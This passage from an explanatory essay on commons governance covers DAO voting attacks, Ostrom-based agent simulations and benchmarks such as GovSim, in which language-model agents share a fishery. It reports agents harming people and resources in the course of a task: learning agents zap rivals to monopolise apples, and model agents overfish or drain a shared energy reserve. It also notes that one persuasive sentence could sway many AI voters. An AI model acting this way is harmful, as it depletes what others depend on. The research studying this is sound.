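Compound had both a snapshot and a timelock, and still came close to losing control of part of its treasury. In July 2024, proposal 289 would have moved 499,000 COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment product run by a group called the Golden Boys. The group's leader, a large investor known as Humpy, had gathered tokens and allies. Earlier versions of the proposal had failed, but this one passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636. The margin of 48,555 votes was less than a tenth of the number of tokens at stake, and only about 13 per cent of all COMP tokens were used to vote.

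Critics called the proposal an attack, while supporters said that they had won a fair vote and that the investment would earn money for Compound. Nobody had broken a rule in the code. The timelock left a few days for bargaining, and Humpy agreed to cancel the proposal, which let Compound keep its tokens, in return for a plan to pay COMP holders part of the service's income.

### Why a bought vote is different

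The irrigators who revise the rules at Nishikanbara have to live with the result, since their fields are on the canal. A token holder can vote and then sell. Suppose a proposal pays a voter *G* and costs the organisation *D*. A voter who owns a fraction *s* of the tokens bears about *sD* of the loss, so the proposal pays if

*G* > *sD*.

If a group with 7 per cent of the tokens took $24 million, it would bear about $1.7 million of the loss through the value of its own tokens. The arithmetic is the same as on Hardin's pasture, with the group's share of the tokens, *s*, in place of 1/*n*. Beanstalk's attacker had repaid the loan before anyone could react, so *s* was effectively zero for the borrowed share of the vote.

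Token holders can also rent out their votes. In April 2025, somebody paid 5 ether, less than $10,000, on a website called LobbyFi to use about 19 million votes in Arbitrum, a DAO that runs a network built on Ethereum. The tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million. The owners kept their tokens and gave up only their votes on that occasion, which they might not have used anyway.

Defenders of token voting have two good replies. Token holders, like shareholders, usually want the organisation to do well because they have money in it. Token voting is also immune to the Sybil problem, because 100 tokens carry 100 votes whether they are held in one account or a hundred.

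Neither reply helps users who hold no tokens. People who borrow from a lending service can lose their collateral if its DAO changes the risk limits, yet they have no vote unless they buy tokens. They can take their money elsewhere, and where moving is easy, competition may push a DAO to consider their interests. But token voting still departs from Ostrom's third principle, which gives people a say because the rules affect them, whether or not they have paid.

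### Repairs and their limits

The simplest fix is to make voters lock up their tokens, so that they share in any damage. In Pahari and colleagues' sample, no DAO that requires this has suffered an attack with bought tokens. But some DAOs require long locks for full voting power, up to four years at the exchange Curve. Many holders therefore give their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them, passes on most of the income and keeps the votes. Convex controls 53 per cent of the votes in Curve this way, and Aura controls 65 per cent in Balancer, another exchange.

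Conviction voting makes support build up over time. If a member backs a proposal with *x*<sub>t</sub> tokens on day *t*, the proposal's conviction from that member is

*C*<sub>t</sub> = *aC*<sub>t−1</sub> + *x*<sub>t</sub>

where *a* is between 0 and 1. The proposal passes when its total conviction reaches a threshold, which is higher for larger requests. With *a* = 0.9, a steady 100 tokens build up to a maximum of 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000. A newcomer with 500 tokens has a conviction of 500 after one day, 950 after two and 1,355 after three. If only tokens held for a full day count, a flash loan gains nothing. A patient buyer still overtakes the small holder on the third day, and the same slowness would be dangerous in an emergency such as MakerDAO's.

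Quadratic voting limits the advantage of wealth by making each extra vote dearer. Casting *n* votes costs *n*² credits, so a member with 100 credits can cast 10 votes and one with 10,000 can cast only 100. But a member who spreads *B* credits evenly over *k* identities gets

*k*√(*B*/*k*) = √(*kB*)

votes. With 100 identities, the member with 100 credits casts 100 votes instead of 10. The method therefore needs a reliable way to establish that each voter is a different person or, among agents, a different operator.

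Identity checks can keep most of the electorate from voting. Goldfinch, a lending DAO, checks only holders who want to vote, and 0.43 per cent of its tokens are registered. Nexus Mutual, an insurer, checks everyone who wants to hold tokens, and 72 per cent of its tokens are registered. Checking people when they join seems to work much better, though the two organisations differ in other ways and Nexus Mutual gives up open membership.

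A second chamber can represent people whom token voting leaves out. Optimism, another network built on Ethereum, has added a house in which each member has one vote, alongside its house of token holders. In 2025 Lido, which invests its users' ether, gave those users the power to delay proposals. If objectors lock up 1 per cent of the ether invested through Lido, approved proposals have to wait longer. If they lock up 10 per cent, no proposals are carried out until the objectors have been able to withdraw their money. Of all these repairs, Lido's comes closest to Ostrom's principle, because the people who can hold up proposals are the ones the rules affect. They still can't write the rules, and their influence depends on how much they have invested.

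Security councils are small groups that can act without waiting for a vote. Arbitrum's constitution set up a council of twelve, nine of whom must agree to an emergency measure. Such a council can stop a theft that voters have approved if a timelock delays it, but it could not have saved Beanstalk, where the vote and the theft happened in a single transaction. Councils also need supervision, and Arbitrum's token holders elect theirs, so whoever dominates ordinary votes may dominate the elections too. Born and colleagues note that in other DAOs the original developers or investors keep a veto.

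### AI agents as voters, delegates and treasurers

An AI agent could read every proposal, which few token holders have time to do. In 2024 members of Arbitrum discussed personal AI agents that would vote for them, and in 2025 the Near Foundation, which supports another blockchain, said it was developing AI delegates that would learn their users' preferences. The investment DAO ai16z started in 2024 with a plan for an AI agent to manage its treasury. *QOC DAO* (2025) proposes moving gradually to a system in which agents score proposals against agreed criteria and the DAO accepts the total without human review. These plans give no evidence of how well such agents would decide. The number of agents already voting is unknown, since contracts can't distinguish addresses controlled by people from those controlled by programs.

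The most detailed measurement comes from *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025), which simulated an agent voting on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and was given forum discussions, market data and the progress of the voting. It chose the winning option 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 76.6 per cent for people who had voted at least five times. The gap looks much smaller when the results are broken down by type of proposal.

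| Type of proposal | Number | Human voters chose the winner | The agent chose the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, calls for a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Yes or no, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| Several options, calls for a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

Weighted by the number of proposals, the human figure is about 88 per cent, so the agent leads by four points instead of sixteen. Most of the votes were also easy to predict, since the winning option received 94 per cent of the voting power on average. On 156 contested proposals, the agent chose the winner only 54.2 per cent of the time. It still reached 91.7 per cent when it had to decide before voting began, so seeing the tally was not the main reason for its success. However, it may have learned some results in training.

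Agreement with the winning side is also a poor test of a delegate, because an agent that always backed the largest holders would score very well and add nothing. On the contested proposals, a typical choice by the agent matched 66.8 per cent of the voters but only 45.3 per cent of the voting power, so it sided more with small holders than with large ones. Whether that makes it a better delegate depends on whom it is supposed to represent.

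*Toward Web 4.0* describes AI voters as both a remedy for low turnout and a new source of concentrated voting power, and recommends capping their combined share of the votes. No DAO has such a cap, and enforcing one would require knowing which addresses belong to agents. Counting delegates would also miss some of this concentration. If a thousand holders appoint a thousand agents that run on the same model, turnout rises, but one persuasive sentence in a proposal might sway all of the agents.

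*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) goes further and has agents write rules. The design draws on Ostrom's work, and its three tiers of contracts roughly follow her three levels of rules. People write the foundational contracts, which agents cannot alter. The middle tier sets out the procedure for making rules, and in the lowest tier agents propose, debate and vote on rules for particular tasks, such as budgets and deadlines. Ordinary software carries out the work, and people judge disputes. Every agent has a registered human owner, who receives its penalties and rewards.

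The agents' power to choose is narrow. People set the quorum, the minimum deposits and the formula for reputation, so agents decide what work gets done but not how they are judged. This protects the owners, who are the ones with something to lose, but it relies on the registry to link each agent to its real owner. Ruan and Zhang planned an experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents sharing a limited pool of resources, and fixed its design in advance. They have not reported a completed evaluation, so it is not yet known whether agents would write good rules under this constitution.

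## Testing the design principles with rule-following and learning agents

Long before AgentCity, researchers built societies of agents on Ostrom's principles. These agents were small programs, not language models, so the researchers could run one institution hundreds of times and switch its principles on or off. Jeremy Pitt's group at Imperial College London programmed its agents' behaviour in advance, including how often they cheated. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, let agents learn to share a resource by trial and error.

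### Six principles as logic

Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012), in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, wrote the first six principles as axioms in event calculus. Each axiom states what an action changes and under what conditions. One of them, slightly simplified, counts offences:

```
report(Monitor, Agent, Amount) initiates offences(Agent) = N + 1 at T
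    if  Monitor holds the role of monitor at T
    and offences(Agent) = N at T
    and Agent's allocation at T is less than Amount
```

Any agent can accuse another of taking too much, but only a monitor's report changes the record. Logicians call the monitor's capacity to change the record institutionalised power, and the axioms distinguish it from physical ability and permission. A member is physically able to take more than its allocation but is not permitted to. If the rules leave expulsion to one officer's discretion, that officer has the power to expel any member, but is permitted to do so only once the member's sanctions reach a set level. If the members decide by vote, the officer has no power to expel a member until the vote goes against that member.

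For the experiments, the researchers translated the axioms into an ordinary program. The first principle was always on, but they could switch off the other five.

| Principle | When it is on | When it is off |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Boundaries | Only members may take units; officers look for outsiders who take them anyway | Always on |
| 2. Local fit | Members request units, and one of them, the head, allocates by queue or by equal ration | First come, first served |
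| 3. Collective choice | Members vote at every step on queue or ration | An outside party chooses every 50 steps |
| 4. Monitoring | A member checks a sample of the others | Nobody checks members |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Offenders lose access for 5, 10 and then 15 steps; the fourth offence means expulsion | Expulsion for the first offence |
| 6. Dispute resolution | Offenders can appeal, and win if they have a clean record for the previous 30 steps | No appeal |

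The simulation met the seventh principle, the right to organise, by default because no outside authority could overrule the members. The researchers left out the eighth, nested layers.

### Adding the principles one at a time

Each run had 100 members and 20 outsiders. The pool held at most 10,000 units, and members together wanted about 4,500 per step. The refill rate changed every 50 steps, from more than 4,500 units in good times to 3,500 or less in bad ones. Half the outsiders stole from the pool. In the harder setting, half the members also took up to 20 per cent more than their allocation, and 5 per cent of members took the wrong amount by mistake. An institution failed if its pool ran out or its last member left, and otherwise lasted 500 steps.

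The table shows the results of 100 runs for each set of principles. The last column is the total that agents took from the pool, in thousands of units. The theoretical maximum was 2,002.

| Members | Principles | What happened | Units taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 1 | Every pool ran out by about step 140 | 597 |
| All honest | 1–2 | A fifth of the institutions lasted more than twice as long | 780 |
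| All honest | 1–3 | All survived | 1,993 |
| Half cheat, some make mistakes | 1–3 | Four-fifths failed before step 140, the rest soon after step 300 | 765 |
| Half cheat, some make mistakes | 1–4 | Few pools ran out, but the institutions expelled far more than 50 members | 1,000 |
| Half cheat, some make mistakes | 1–5 | No pool ran out | 1,537 |
| Half cheat, some make mistakes | 1–6 | Very few pools ran out, and more members stayed | 1,581 |

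The results of Pitt and colleagues don't support their conclusion that the principles are necessary, as well as sufficient, for an institution of this kind to endure. Three principles were enough when members were honest, and every pool survived with five in the harder setting. Adding appeals raised the total by 3 per cent but let a few institutions fail, because the head sometimes believed a cheat, who then had less reason to reform. The researchers also kept the first principle on and added the other five in a single order, so they tested only six of the 32 possible combinations.

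The largest gain came from collective choice, which raised the total from 780 to 1,993. But this comparison changed both who chose the rule and how often they could change it. The outside party chose between queue and ration by the same process as the voters, but only once every 50 steps, while the members could switch at every step. An administrator who checked the pool as often might have done just as well. The result is good evidence for adjusting rules quickly, but it provides little evidence about who should adjust them. Voting also used no resources in the simulation.

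The simulation gives stronger evidence that graduated sanctions retain members who make honest mistakes than that they reform cheats. Only about 50 members were cheats, so an institution that expelled far more than 50 for a first offence was losing members who had made honest mistakes. Cheats did reform under graduated sanctions, but the researchers had programmed offenders to reconsider their behaviour after a penalty. The simulation therefore shows what graduated sanctions achieve if penalties change behaviour, which is uncertain for an AI agent that may not remember them.

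A related experiment has the same weakness. Pitt, Busquets and Riveret (2013), in *The pursuit of computational justice in open systems*, describe agents that could join rival institutions and vote on who enforced the rules. Even when each agent began with a 20 per cent chance of complying, institutions eventually formed in which nearly all agents complied. However, each agent became more likely to comply whenever most members of its institution had just complied, and less likely otherwise. Real operators may not imitate the majority so readily.

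### Too much monitoring

In the 2012 simulation, each check on a member used 50 units from the pool, as much as a member requested on average. Checking 10 per cent of members therefore used about 500 units per step, and checking 1 per cent used about 50. The table shows the total taken, again in thousands of units, in runs without graduated sanctions, appeals or honest mistakes.

| Members | No checks | 1 per cent checked | 10 per cent checked |
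|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 1,987 | 1,829 | 405 |
| Half cheat | 606 | 734 | 1,306 |

Heavy monitoring more than doubled the total when half the members cheated, but it emptied every pool before step 150 when everyone was honest. So the right amount of monitoring depends on how many members cheat, which an institution can hardly know without monitoring them.

Letting the agents set the level of monitoring themselves did not solve this. In a later experiment that Pitt and colleagues report, the head could order more checks after each reported violation. Frequent cheating led to so many checks that they would have used up the whole pool, so the researchers had to cap them. They concluded that excessive monitoring and harsh penalties can wreck such a system as easily as cheating can.

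The designers chose how many resources a check used. Checking server logs takes few resources, so agents that share a server could do much more monitoring than the agents in this test. The warning applies better where a check takes many resources, for instance if a language model has to read an agent's whole output.

### Voting on who deserves what

The later experiments used a different game, in which agents filled the pool themselves. In each round, an agent generates *g* units and needs *q*, which is always more than *g*. It puts *p* units into the pool, demands some, receives an allocation and takes *r*′. It ends the round with *R* = *r*′ + *g* − *p*, and its utility is

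- *aq* + *b*(*R* − *q*), if *R* is at least *q*
- *aR* − *c*(*q* − *R*), if it is less

with *a* > *c* > *b*. Suppose these are 3, 2 and 1, and an agent generates 4 units and needs 6. Alone, it gets 3 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 8. If it puts in all 4 units and receives 6, it gets 18, and if it then receives nothing, it gets −12. An agent that hides its 4 units and still receives 6 gets 22. It can also cheat by exaggerating its demand or by taking more than its allocation.

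If three such agents pool their 12 units, two can have all they need. If they take turns, each averages (18 + 18 − 12)/3 = 8, the same as it would get alone. In general, pooling does not raise the total under this formula, because an extra unit is worth the same to any agent that is still short.

Whether an agent stayed in the pool depended on a separate measure, satisfaction, which rose when the agent received its full demand and fell otherwise. An agent left after several rounds with satisfaction below a threshold. Equal rations do badly on this measure because, when resources are scarce, any agent that demands more than the ration loses satisfaction every round.

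Pitt and colleagues therefore let some agents have their full demand while others waited. To decide the order, they drew on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who listed seven grounds on which people claim a share: equality, need, productive contribution, effort, socially useful service, supply and demand, and merit. Rescher thought that none was adequate alone and that a fair division had to identify the claims that were legitimate in context and reconcile them. The researchers dropped merit and turned the other six into eight rankings based on agents' records. For example, they measured effort by the number of rounds an agent had been present, and useful service by the time it had spent as head.

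Each ranking of *n* agents gives *n* points to the first, *n* − 1 to the second, and so on. If *w*<sub>k</sub> is the weight of ranking *k* and *b*<sub>k</sub>(*i*) the points it gives agent *i*, the agent's score is

*B*(*i*) = Σ *w*<sub>k</sub>*b*<sub>k</sub>(*i*).

Agents queue in order of score, highest first, and receive their full demands until the pool is empty. The table adapts an example from *Distributive Justice*, a set of lecture slides by Pitt and Mertzani (2024), and uses three of the rankings.

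| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution: has put in most | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Need: has asked for least | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Equality: has received least | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Score with equal weights | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| Score with weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

If the pool holds 12 units and each agent asks for 6, then under equal weights C and B receive 6 each and A receives nothing. The second set of weights favours contribution, so A and C receive 6 each and B receives nothing. The "need" criterion is odd in that agents rank higher when they ask for less, presumably so that nobody gains by exaggerating needs the institution can't observe.

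After each round, the agents vote on the weights, which start equal. Each agent gives the most points to the ranking that places it highest and splits points between tied rankings. A prefers contribution, B prefers need and C prefers equality. Contribution gets 5.5 points, need 6 and equality 6.5. The average is 6, so equality gains weight and contribution loses it. A loses the vote even though it contributed the most and received nothing in that round.

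Each round without an allocation lowers A's average, so A climbs the equality ranking. If A reaches first place there, with B second and C last, its score under equal weights rises to 2.33 and it goes to the front of the queue. A series of unfair rounds can therefore produce a fair total. If two agents get 6 units each in a round and the third gets none, the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, is 0.33 for that round. If each agent misses one of three such rounds, their totals are equal and the index is zero.

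In the experiments, only the method with all the rankings and a vote on their weights produced an institution that lasted and benefited honest agents. That method was also fairer over time than rationing or fixed weights, and honest agents preferred to join institutions that used it. This is better evidence for collective choice than the 2012 result, because one comparison kept the same rankings and removed only the vote. But the fairness result follows partly from the design, because the researchers measured inequality in how much of its demand each agent had received, and three of the eight rankings existed to even out what agents received. The method might still be unfair to A by a standard that rewarded contribution.

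### When the rules can change themselves

The agents in these experiments voted within limits set by the researchers. In 2012 they could choose between queue and ration, but they could not choose the head or the method of counting votes, and there were no constitutional rules. Pitt and Mertzani (2024), in *Sustainability*, explain why lifting such limits is risky. The philosopher Peter Suber argued that a system whose rules allow unrestricted changes to themselves ends in contradiction or indeterminacy. Pitt and Mertzani give the example of a short program that answers the same question "true" or "false" depending on which of two rules the computer tries first, because trying one deletes a fact that the other needs. *Knowledge Management for Self-Organised Resource Allocation* treats self-modification as a basic dilemma for designers of systems that must adapt to changing values.

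Other work has extended the approach to new resources. Pitt and Diaconescu (2017), in *Interactional Justice for Sustainable Management of Common-Pool Resources*, argue that networks of connected devices contain both a knowledge commons and a resource commons, and that the same principles can govern both. Ospina and Sánchez (2025) combined social institutions, distributive justice and adaptive strategies in a model of ad hoc networks, which have no central controller.

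### Agents that learn by trial and error

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) removed the programmed cheating rates. Its agents moved around a grid and collected apples, which were their only reward. At each step, an empty spot had a 10 per cent chance of regrowing an apple if more than four apples were nearby, and a 1 per cent chance if one or two were. If none were nearby, nothing grew back until the game reset after 1,000 steps.

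Each agent had a neural network that estimated the future reward from each of eight possible actions. The agent usually took the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tried a random one, and adjusted its estimates based on the result. One action fired a beam that took any agent it hit out of play for 25 steps. Firing it brought no reward and used up time.

A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. Groups went through three phases:

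1. For about 900 games, apples stayed plentiful. The agents wandered at random at first, then learned to head for dense patches and to stop using the beam.
2. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each game. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
3. After about 1,500 games, the harvest began to recover, and eventually it slightly passed its original level. The agents had learned to remove their rivals with the beam.

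The apples had time to regrow because the beam removed agents from the game for a while, not because the agents had learned restraint. If each agent spends a quarter of the game removed, 12 agents harvest only as much as nine would. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the game ended.

In another experiment, only one of the 12 agents had the beam. It learned to keep the others out of one area, where it maintained a healthy stock and collected more than they did. The others depleted most of the rest of the map. When all the agents had beams, walls with a single entrance made areas easier to defend and rewards more unequal. The first agent to learn to defend an area took most of the reward for a long time, and on a map with one especially rich area, the others never caught up.

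Individual incentives also led to more conflict than was good for the group. Late in training, an agent did better with a policy that used the beam, whatever the others did, but the group collected the most when seven agents did not use it.

The depletion is more informative here than in the earlier simulations because these agents learned to overharvest without being told to. The experiment also shows that agents can use a penalty for a purpose its designers did not intend. The beam resembles a sanction, but the agents used it on competitors whether or not those competitors had taken too much, and the game set no harvest limit. Perolat and colleagues acknowledge that their agents could not bargain, seek agreement or appeal to an official, as people do. The experiment therefore tests exclusion but not most of Ostrom's principles. People in a similar laboratory game also divided the resource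 into territories, but they could have reached that solution by other means.

Later experiments studied how learning agents come to uphold rules. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) reports that even pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and follow rules. *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (2020) applies multi-agent learning to resources that a networked system controls.

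Learning by trial and error also requires a commons that agents can ruin repeatedly without lasting harm. The apple harvest declined for about 600 games before it started to recover, and each game began with a full stock. A fishery does not reset this way, and if an operator renewed a token budget every month, 600 rounds would take 50 years. Operators could train agents in a simulation first, where ruining the commons does little harm, but the agents might then learn habits that suit only the simulation, such as firing the beam at anyone who comes near.

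## Whether language-model agents conserve a shared resource unaided

The learning agents in DeepMind's apple game ruined their commons hundreds of times before the harvest recovered. Language models have had no such practice, but their training text covers overfishing and overgrazing at length. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether groups of language-model agents can conserve a shared resource without a ruler, quotas or penalties.

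### The GovSim lake

The standard test is GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately chooses how many tons to catch.
2. The program carries out all the catches at once and tells everyone who caught what.
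3. The agents discuss whatever they like in ordinary language.
4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again.

A run lasts at most 12 months. The researchers worded the prompts to explain these rules without encouraging cooperation or greed. An agent's reward is the fish it catches.

The sustainability threshold is the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's. If the lake holds *h* tons, that is the largest *x* for which

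min(100, 2(*h* − *x*)) ≥ *h*,

or half the stock. In a full lake, the threshold is 50 tons. If each agent catches 10, 50 tons remain and the lake refills to 100. If each catches 12, only 40 remain and the next month starts with 80. The threshold is then 40 tons, or 8 each, so 10 tons each has become too much. Agents who went back to 10 would shrink the lake to 60, then 20, then nothing. They could restore it by catching 6 tons each for one month.

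Even a selfish agent benefits from restraint in this game, as long as the others also hold back. Five agents that each catch 10 tons a month get 120 tons each over the year, compared with 20 if they empty the lake at once. An agent that takes 60 tons while the others take 10 each empties the lake and gets half of what it could have caught. But an agent can gain by taking 14 tons a month if the others cut back to 9 each to save the lake.

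Two other versions use the same arithmetic, one with shepherds sharing a pasture and the other with factory owners polluting a river.

### The results in 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three stories, with all five agents on the same model.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average catch per agent (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
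| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight others | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20.0 to 24.0 |

With most models, the resource collapsed in the first month. Even with the best model, GPT-4o, it lasted the full year in only 8 of 15 runs, and the agents earned little more than half of what the resource could have supplied.

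The researchers tested the effect of discussion by removing it for the four models that had survived in more than a tenth of their runs. They report that communication reduced overuse by 21 per cent. The agents mostly negotiated limits and shared information, and only about 1 per cent of their remarks were excuses or attempts to punish somebody. Discussion therefore helped without sanctions, as it did in Ostrom's laboratory games.

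In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a pattern before a fifth joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and no knowledge of what had happened before. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent. This difference of only three runs in fifteen could be chance, but the average catch per agent also fell by almost half, from 66.0 to 34.8 tons. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large catch at first and cut back after the others objected.

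### "What if everyone did that?"

Moral philosophers use the term universalization for asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. To prompt this reasoning, Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to the agents' memories warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Average survival rose by four months and the average catch by 29 units, excluding cases that had already survived as long as possible.

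The added sentence asked agents to imagine everyone acting alike, but it also told them the sustainable limit, which many could not work out. When the researchers asked each model on its own how much to harvest, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time. Models that were better at calculating the limit also kept the resource going for longer. The sentence may therefore have worked mainly by giving agents the limit. A prompt that gave the limit without the moral question would help to separate the two effects.

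The moral question of what would happen if everyone acted alike can be enough to make trial-and-error learners conserve a shared resource. *Kant-Q* (2026) built that assumption into the learning rule of simple agents, not language models, and trained them on the GovSim fishery. Five of them settled on 10 tons each and lasted all 12 months.

### Replication and mixed groups

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery test with three runs per model in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* and confirmed the main results. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and the newer DeepSeek-V3 sustained the fishery for the full year in every run, while the smaller models' fisheries collapsed within two months. With the universalization sentence, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 went from one month to twelve, but the two Llama-2 models' fisheries still collapsed in the first month.

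Curvo and colleagues also tested groups that mixed models. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted 12 months in every run. The GPT-4o-mini agent overfished at first, then agreed to a limit once the others proposed one. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three survived, and with three or four, the lake collapsed almost immediately. The agents can't talk until after the first catch, which is often too late. If three agents take 20 tons each and two take 10 each, only 20 tons remain when discussion begins.

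Mixed groups sometimes failed even when most of their agents came from a model that succeeded on its own. GPT-4-turbo agents always survived among themselves, but four of them lasted an average of only 3.7 months when grouped with one GPT-4o-mini agent.

### Newer models without discussion

Most tests of newer models have removed the discussion among agents. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents shared a pool of $120. After they took money each round, the remainder doubled, up to a maximum of $120. GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B each lasted 12 rounds in all five runs. The reasoning model o4-mini did so in two of five.

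These scores look much better than those of 2024, but agents gain less by overharvesting in Borah's game. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what is left. When all four take the sustainable $15, each earns 5 + 15 = $20. An agent that takes $30 while the others still take $15 earns 10 + 11.25 = $21.25, or about 6 per cent more. In GovSim, doubling the catch from 10 tons to 20 doubles that month's reward. This difference may explain why GPT-4o-mini survived every run of Borah's game, while its fishery in GovSim collapsed in a month.

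Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, kept GovSim's payoffs and ran 50 games of each story with Qwen3.5-35B, a mid-sized open model. The table shows the average share of the 12 rounds for which the resource survived under three ways of prompting the agents to reason.

| What each agent does before choosing | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the most useful action | 46.5% | 21.3% | 11.7% |
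| Predicts the others' actions and responds | 63.3% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Works out a division of the resource and takes its own part | 99.0% | 72.0% | 84.5% |

Yuan and colleagues argue that predicting other agents' behavior can backfire, because an agent that expects others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. The results only partly support this, since one of the two other prediction methods they tested did worse than no prediction and the other did better. The result in the third row is clearer: agents that thought about how to share the resource conserved it without communicating, because they used the same model and reached much the same division.

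Whether agents conserve a shared resource also depends on how much they must give up to do so. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues gave four agents their own supplies of electricity and a shared reserve that refilled itself. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3, were instructed to keep their own service running and could reduce their demand. All three models preserved the reserve when the group's demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20 per cent above that rate, all three drained it. By rounds 5 to 7 the average reserve had fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest, and the agents' own service later suffered.

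The researchers calculated that purely selfish users who valued each round 5 per cent less than the one before would sustain the reserve. The agents acted as if they cared much less about the future than that, so self-interest alone does not explain their behaviour.

### Hundreds of agents

Running hundreds of language models through every round of a game is expensive. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead asked each model to describe a strategy and then turn it into code, which could play any number of rounds. For each game, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies for users who wanted to help the group and 512 for selfish users.

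In the common-pool game, a player takes either a restrained share of the stock or twice as much. If everyone takes double from a full stock, the stock is emptied and never recovers. Groups made up entirely of Claude's or GPT's cooperative strategies did well at every size from 4 to 256. Gemini's did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 they achieved only half of the possible welfare, measured from the worst total payoff to the best.

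The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of anyone earning more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, groups of four achieved 91 per cent of the possible welfare in the common-pool game, and cooperative users made up 56 per cent of the population. With groups of 64, those figures were 15 per cent and 19 per cent.

Willis and colleagues think that random grouping protects cooperation in small groups. If half the users are cooperative, one in sixteen random groups of four will contain only cooperative users, who prosper and attract imitators. A random group of 64 would almost never be entirely cooperative.

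The strategies could not talk, recognise one another or penalise anyone, and half were selfish because the prompt asked for selfish strategies. The result therefore shows where competition between users could lead without institutions, not what the models do by default. Other researchers have begun to add institutions to such games. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) adds leaders, and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets agents write their own laws.

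### Telling agents whom they like

Adding a few lines about how agents relate to one another can affect whether the lake they share in the GovSim simulation survives. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told agents how they regarded one another, how far they trusted one another, or how readily they followed one another's proposals. Each statement was either fully positive or fully negative. The researchers combined survival, catch, equality and overuse into a score out of 100.

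In groups of three, GPT-4.1 agents scored more than 80 points higher with positive relations than with negative ones. Across four models and three kinds of relation, 10 of the 12 differences were clearly above zero. The two uncertain differences were both for Qwen-3-32B.

Positive statements did not reliably raise the score compared with no statement. Even telling agents that their relations were neutral lowered it in 11 of 12 comparisons.

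Shen and colleagues also varied which pairs of agents in groups of five had a stated relation. The pairs formed a chain, a star around one agent, or a branching tree, though all the agents could still talk to each other. For Llama-3.3-70B agents that readily followed one another, the gain over stating no relation was 41.0 points with the chain, 27.2 with the star and 0.3 with the tree. Each arrangement had only five runs, so the ranking may not hold with more runs.

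### Do stronger models conserve better?

Among the models of 2024, the stronger ones clearly conserved a shared resource unaided. The weaker ones did not, probably because they could not work out how much was safe to take. This is now less of a problem. When Borah tested six models on choosing a sustainable amount, all of them got at least 82 per cent of the questions right.

Among models that can do the arithmetic, a model's strength predicts much less about how well it conserves the resource. In Borah's game, GPT-4o-mini did as well as GPT-5, and o4-mini did worse than either. When Borah let one of the four agents move last and take everything that was left, GPT-4o groups still survived every run, while GPT-5 groups survived none.

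Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models cooperate less than others. This is consistent with the GovSim results because the two games reward different behaviour. In the group project used by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, an agent always earned more in a given round by keeping its tokens. In GovSim's lake, a selfish but patient agent gains from restraint if it expects the same of others. Better reasoning about self-interest could therefore produce more free-riding in the group project and more conservation in the lake.

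The evidence so far suggests that a model needs enough skill to work out the sustainable limit, and that beyond that point incentives, discussion and prompts matter more than further skill. None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026, so results for those models could differ.

### What a fishery in a prompt can show

Reid and colleagues cite GovSim as evidence that agents deplete shared resources. GovSim supports that warning only to the extent that agents treat real resources as they treat simulated fish.

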